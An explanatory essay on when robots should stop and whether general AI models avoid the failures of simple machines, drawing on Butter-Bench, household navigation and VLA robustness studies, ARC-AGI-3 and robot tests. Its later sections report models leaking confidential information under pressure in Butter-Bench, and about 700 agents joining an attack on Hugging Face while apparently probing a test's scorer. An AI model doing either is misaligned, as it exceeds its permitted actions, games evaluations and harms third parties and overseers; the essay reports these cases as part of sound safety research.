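Careful stopping does not always take longer. At a second point in the arm's movement, both stops took about 0.7 seconds, but the tilt was 5.0 degrees with the liquid model and 8.3 degrees without it. The arm was moving mostly up or down at that point, and less sideways motion probably meant less sloshing.

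The extra time matters when someone is close. At the first stopping point the arm was moving at about 0.49 metres per second. If it had slowed at a steady rate, it would have covered about

0.49 × 0.72 / 2 ≈ 0.18 m

in the plain stop and 0.24 metres in the careful one. Someone who steps in 20 centimetres ahead is far enough away for the first stop but not for the second. The robot must then either throw the water or hit the person. To keep a better option open, it would have had to move more slowly or react from further away.

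This supports the argument of Tsai and colleagues, but it also shows that the robot needs an accurate model of its load. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the pendulum in their model 50% too long, the arm braked too hard and the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees. A robot that did not identify its load as a liquid would do worse, since it would make the plain stop. Tsai and colleagues accept that existing methods preserve a safe response only when their models of the load and the hazards are correct. Their proposal specifies what engineers should maintain, but the robot still has to detect that an unfamiliar load has changed its options.

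### The vacuum after first contact

A robot vacuum also loses safe options as it works. Before it touches dog mess, it can turn away, stop or drive back to its charging dock without spreading anything. Once its wheels are dirty, driving to the dock spreads the mess.

Suppose a vacuum has just run over something soft and estimates a probability p that it is dog mess. The figures below measure how bad each outcome is, in minutes of the owner's time or the equivalent in annoyance. They are illustrative, except for the 180 minutes, which is how long Newton spent cleaning.

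| Action | If it is mess | If it is harmless | Average cost at p = 2% | Average cost at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 180 | 0 | 3.6 | 90 |
| Stop on the spot | 20 | 10 | 10.2 | 15 |
| Drive to the dock | 60 | 10 | 11 | 35 |
| Stop and wake the owner | 35 | 15 | 15.4 | 25 |
| Stop and ask an owner who is awake nearby | 22 | 2 | 2.4 | 12 |

The 10 minutes counted for a needless stop represent the unfinished floor. An owner who is awake can check the spot and restart the vacuum, so a false alarm wastes only two minutes.

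At night, the choice is between carrying on and stopping. By the same comparison of expected losses as in Chow's rule, stopping is better when

20p + 10(1 − p) < 180p

which is true when p is above about 5.9%. Driving to the dock is never the best choice here, because it costs more than stopping if the wheels are dirty and saves nothing if they are clean. Waking the owner isn't worth it either. The mess will keep until the morning, when the owner can read a message from the vacuum.

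By day, asking is the best choice for any p between about 1% and 80%. Above that, the robot might as well stop without asking. But these figures assume that the owner answers promptly and that questions are rare. If the vacuum asked about every crumb, answering at two minutes a question would soon be worse for the owner than an unfinished floor.

Different households would choose different numbers. If the dock is a metre away on a tiled floor, the trail is short and easy to wipe up, so driving there may be hardly worse than stopping. If the vacuum stops at the top of a dark staircase, someone may trip over it. Stopping remains better than carrying on across a much wider range of numbers. For a vacuum that was certain it had hit mess, carrying on would become the better choice only if the damage it caused fell from 180 minutes to below 20, with the other numbers unchanged.

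### When to stop

The cost of stopping has two parts, the harm done by the stop itself and the harm that builds up while the machine stands still:

cost of stopping = S + c × W

The total harm from stopping is S + cW, where S is the harm from the stop itself, c is the harm per minute of standing still, and W is the number of minutes until someone takes over or the machine can safely continue. Stopping is best when this total is lower than the expected harm of every other action the machine can still take.

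For a vacuum on a rug, S and c are both close to zero, so it can wait all night. For the arm, S matters most, and a gentler stop reduces it if there is room for one. For a taxi at a dark junction, c is small until an ambulance comes up behind it. W can grow from seconds to many minutes when hundreds of taxis are asking for help at once. Parking at the kerb lowers c, and asking fewer unnecessary questions lowers W.

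Stopping can be the right response even when delay is dangerous. Every minute mattered for the woman trapped under the Cruise car, but staying put was right because any movement was likely to injure her further. When rescuers arrived, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed her.

Comparing these harms is hard because the machine may have to do it in a situation it has misinterpreted. The Cruise car's fallbacks included an emergency stop, but the car chose among them based on a wrong classification. Designers can avoid this by fixing the choice in advance where one option is seldom much worse than the others. A vacuum that has run over something soft and unknown can stay where it is, and a car that has hit something can wait until a person has looked.

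Stopping is not always the right default for a self-driving car when traffic lights are dark, because whether it should wait depends partly on how many other cars in its fleet are already waiting. The car cannot learn that number from its own cameras, but the company can count the requests from its cars and tell the whole fleet.

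## Do more general systems escape the problem?

The Roomba could only clean floors, and the software in a Waymo car can only drive. Some newer robots get their instructions from language models, which are general systems that can also write essays and computer programs. People disagree about whether these systems will make the vacuum's kind of mistake less often, or just as often but with more skill.

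One side attributes these failures to a lack of ability. Newton's vacuum had no sensor that could identify dog mess and no causal model of how contact spreads it. More general systems have more of these abilities, so on this view the failures will fade as systems improve.

The opposing argument is that greater ability doesn't ensure better aims. As the CoinRun agents showed, a skilful system can have learned the wrong aim, and a more able one might pursue it more effectively. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could extend human values to new situations, gives a reason to expect aims to lag behind ability, which is that experience can correct a system's false beliefs but doesn't test its values in the same way. A robot that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway will hit the glass, but one that gives a vase no value can break it and finish making the coffee without any sign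 that it has made a mistake.

Armstrong also points out that both sides can read the same record as strong confirmation of their view. When iRobot taught the j7+ to avoid dog mess, one side could say that a failure had disappeared. The other could say that people had patched one failure after years of complaints, and that the robot would still encounter unfamiliar objects.

To decide between the two views, researchers need to test systems on situations that developers haven't patched, and compare one generation of models with the next. They also need to examine how the remaining failures happen. A robot that drops a cup lacks skill, while one that smoothly delivers the wrong cup has the skill but the wrong goal. Asking the system what it should do also helps, since it may answer correctly and still act differently.

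How much a robot vacuum's failure can teach us about more capable systems depends on how broadly we describe it. The description "it drove over dog mess" is useful mainly to people who make vacuums, while "it carried on because it did not measure the damage" could apply to a system of any ability. But an engineer can't tell what to fix from a description as broad as "AI systems sometimes do harm".

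### A language model in charge of a robot vacuum's base

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, put language models in control of a small office robot built on iRobot's Create 3 base. The model chose from simple commands, such as driving a set distance, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message. The robot's software handled the details of steering, so the test mostly measured the model's judgement.

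The researchers built six tasks around a request to pass the butter. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people also did the tasks through a web page, using the same commands and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
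| Find packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Identify butter bag | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice person has moved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait for pick-up | 67% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan long route | 100% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 27% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

In the fourth task, the person who had asked for the butter was no longer at the desk marked on the map. The robot only had to ask where they were or look elsewhere, but no model did either in any of its five attempts. Five failures are weak evidence about a single model, since its true success rate could be as high as 45%. Thirty failures across six models are much stronger evidence, and put the average success rate below about 10%.

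In the waiting task, the robot had to stay until the person had taken the butter. Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot to its dock six seconds later. The models succeeded 10% of the time on average, but people succeeded only 67% of the time (two out of three). Elsewhere, the paper reports a 50% success rate for people on tasks that need confirmation, and acknowledges that they also found the messaging setup difficult. The models' instructions described the office as very busy and allowed questions only when a task required them, which may also have lowered the models' scores on both tasks. Gemini ER 1.5 still asked too many questions, and failed three of its five full deliveries as a result.

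Some of the other scores are misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 got 0% for identifying the butter bag, but in one run it tentatively picked the right bag, turned to get a better view, lost track of its position and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues note that seeking more information is usually a good response to uncertainty. They attribute the model's 60% for route planning to luck, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot around a corner towards the kitchen.

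They also conclude that training for robotics did not help, since Gemini ER 1.5, which Google tuned for robots, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence is weak because Google did not say which model it had tuned, and Gemini ER 1.5's response times resembled those of the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference may therefore come from the underlying model rather than the robotics training.

The model also steered the robot down stairs at first, because nobody had told it that the robot had wheels. Once told, it began to avoid stairs, though it often failed to tell them from ramps. It once tried to warn people about some stairs by moving the robot closer to photograph them, and drove it off the edge. The model's aim was sensible, so this failure supports the first side. The failure also supports restricting what a robot can do, since a Roomba's cliff sensors can stop it at a drop even though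 it has no concept of stairs.

Another failure occurred during early development, when the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was low. Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded to repeated instructions to dock with pages of theatrical text, including a mock musical. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt.

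With the battery low and the charger supposedly broken, the researchers then pressured the models by offering a repair in return for confidential information. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of an open laptop, perhaps without understanding that the document on it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers count revealing the location as a security weakness, but it is easy to defend because the user had just offered to go and close the laptop.

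No paper seems to report Butter-Bench scores for later models. The 40% score therefore applies only to the models of 2025, and we can't use the benchmark to measure how much newer models have improved.

### Knowing what needs care

*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots take more care around some obstacles than others. The study simulated 625 trips through kitchens and swapped different obstacles into the same place on each route. Some were living, such as a baby or a dog, some were fragile, such as a vase, and some were robust, such as a cushion. A careful robot should pass a baby more slowly and at a greater distance than a cushion.

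Their caution score compares each pair of obstacle groups. If there are no ties, the score for one measure on one route is

(pairs in the expected order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

Suppose the robot keeps 20 centimetres from a crate, 35 from a vase and 30 from a child. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, but the child should get more room than the vase, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The final score averages this over seven measures of distance, speed and smoothness, and over the routes and layouts. A robot that treats everything alike scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

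Some of the robots used a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In the others, a vision-language model either picked the next point to drive to or wrote a program containing distances and speeds.

| What the model produces | Successful trips without a collision | Caution score |
|---|---|---|
| Movements (VLA) | 40.6–57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
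| Next point to drive to | 77.8–89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| A program with distances and speeds | 94.9–99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

The VLAs hit something on about half the trips where they reached the goal. Their negative caution scores suggest that they took less care around living things, but those scores come from only six of the 35 combinations of layout and route.

The researchers then checked whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. They asked one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, only for a suitable distance and speed for each obstacle, and its answers scored 0.98. When it also had to write the program, the numbers in the program scored 0.45 and the robot's motion scored 0.38.

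Getting the numbers separately and then putting them into the program raised the score for the numbers to 0.97, but the motion score reached only 0.39 because of a geometric problem. For example, if the program keeps a robot with a radius of 25 centimetres at least 50 centimetres from a child, the robot's centre never comes closer than 75 centimetres. If the program slows the robot only when its centre is within 60 centimetres of the child, the robot never slows down. This problem occurred on every trip.

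When the model set the distance first and then sized the slow zone to fit, the slower speed took effect on 59% of trips and the motion score rose to 0.58. But the share of all trips that reached the goal without a collision fell from 98.6% to 95.7%.

Safety instructions did not help one VLA avoid collisions. It completed 38.7% of its trips without a collision when given no safety instruction, and did no better when the instructions named the obstacle, asked for great care or told it to slow down. In another VLA, the part that interprets images and text could still put the obstacles in roughly the right order when asked for distances and speeds, scoring 0.573, but the robot's motion had a negative score.

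These failures don't fit either side neatly. The models had much of the relevant knowledge, but it did not affect how the robots moved, and nothing suggests that the robots were competently pursuing some other goal. Better engineering let the robots use some of that knowledge, which favours the first side. A larger model helped with one method of control but made almost no difference with another. All the models were small ones that anyone can download, so the largest models may do better.

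### Moving the camera and changing the soup

Tests of robot arms show how little has to change before a VLA fails. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took a standard set of simulated tasks called LIBERO and made seven kinds of change to them. Here are the success rates of three of their ten models under some of the changes:

| Model | Original scene | New background | Moved camera | Arm starts in a new position |
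|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Rewording the instructions seemed to matter much less. To find out why, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, so it had apparently been ignoring the words. The researchers then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

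This is the kind of failure the second side describes. The arm could still do its old task, but it was no longer doing what the user asked. In training, the scene alone was enough to predict the right action, so the model could succeed without using the instruction.

Robots have improved since then, though unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a controller that succeeded 96.2% of the time when the arm started in a new position, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten models in 2025. When the camera was moved, the new controller succeeded only 60.9% of the time, while its best competitor reached about 76%. Another recent model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), did just as well when the researchers reworded its instructions, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when they moved the camera.

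Training can fix much of the camera problem. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a VLA's success rate fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved. Training it on pictures from different viewpoints raised success with a moved camera to 74.7%, but lowered success with the usual camera to 78.7%. Showing it the same moment from two viewpoints and training it to act consistently worked better, giving 87.2% with a moved camera and 94.2% with the usual one. The improvement is real, but the researchers knew that the camera would move, so both sides can cite the result as support, as Armstrong would expect.

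A far more serious failure of general models came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents clearly did not lack ability, but unfamiliar conditions may not have been to blame either, since a system may learn in training to pursue a high score and then do so everywhere.

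### Learning unfamiliar games

The first side's best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people without special training have solved each game.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the games came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the information it can draw on at each step. The lower score is the one to compare with March, and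 it is a rise of about 62 percentage points in six months.

The foundation scores models on semi-private games, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. Developers can still practise on the public games, which share the same general format. Armstrong argues that once someone turns a problem into a benchmark, developers can usually modify a system to solve it. This makes the rise in scores less conclusive, but each game has its own rules, and a model that learns them during play does something the Roomba could not.

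Earlier models had trouble carrying what they learned from one level to the next. ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that it still finished in 37 actions. This success made the theory look right. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

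Most days in a home likewise don't expose a robot vacuum's flaws. A vacuum that treats everything soft as floor will work well for months if the only soft things in its path are rugs. Astra's score suggests that it makes fewer errors of this kind than the earlier models, although the score alone does not show whether the model understood each level it passed.

Success in these games is evidence that a general system can work out unfamiliar rules without being taught each one, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would be safe in a home. A game signals when the player has completed a level, and a wrong move usually sets the player back little more than a move. A robot gets no such signal when it has dirtied a rug, and its next move may spread the mess. The robot also has to see and touch things accurately before reasoning can help.

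### General models with robot bodies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that robots rarely demonstrate that their skills transfer to new objects, places and tasks, and that nobody should assume they do without a demonstration. Tests of general models on robots in 2026 give some more direct evidence.

In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had language models supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), which proposed each movement of a simulated arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. On 40 familiar tasks, the VLA did worse under every language model than it did alone. The researchers then added three new tasks that the VLA could not do. On these, two older Claude models accepted its proposals about as often as before, while Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer. Only Claude Mythos Preview completed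 a significant share of the new tasks.

The newer models were better at recognising when the usual routine was failing, which is what a detector should do under the second view. They could not always do anything about it, and Mythos Preview overruled the VLA too often on familiar tasks. Independent tests would be welcome because Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the study, though it did report its models' failures.

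In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot using a camera picture with a crosshair drawn over it. The model recognised a small bin ahead, but judged it to be safely to the left of the crosshair and kept walking. The bin was directly in front, and the robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before people stepped in. The model had identified the object correctly, which Newton's vacuum could not have done, but it still carried on after the collision. None of the models tested could steer the robot once around the office corridors.

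GPT-6 Astra, the model with the high score on unfamiliar games, has since done much better with simulated robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 sets of tasks. Where training demonstrations were available, Astra first studied them and wrote itself notes and small programs, with no retraining. On most of the sets, it could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, a set of tasks for robot arms, and 87.3% on a set for robot hands. On four tasks from a set for humanoid robots, the demonstrations raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% with the usual number of steps. The demonstrations helped less as the tasks became less similar to them.

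The extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo, because it could see that an attempt had failed and try something else. This is a big advance on a vacuum that never registered a failure. But trying again works only if the first attempt did no lasting damage, and the study found that Astra could not reliably recover from irreversible mistakes. On real robots, safety and wear also limit the number of attempts. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models controlling real arms on six RoboDojo tasks. The models could handle a variety of tasks, but were not yet precise or efficient enough to complete them in a practical number of actions.

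The Astra study also describes a prototype of a harder test, which comes closer to separating the two sides. The robot gets no demonstrations of the tasks, is judged on whether the result is useful to a person, and works in a world that keeps changing while the model computes its next action. Astra struggled to work out unfamiliar mechanisms, and its view of the scene could be out of date by the time it acted. It also sometimes lost track of its own changes, such as a refrigerator it had left open.

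A robot that leaves a refrigerator open may have forgotten the door, or it may have learned to treat anything outside the current step as unimportant. To find out which, a tester could remind it that the door is open and let it continue. If it closes the door, better memory would probably solve the problem. If it agrees that the door should be closed but still carries on with the task, better memory will not be enough.
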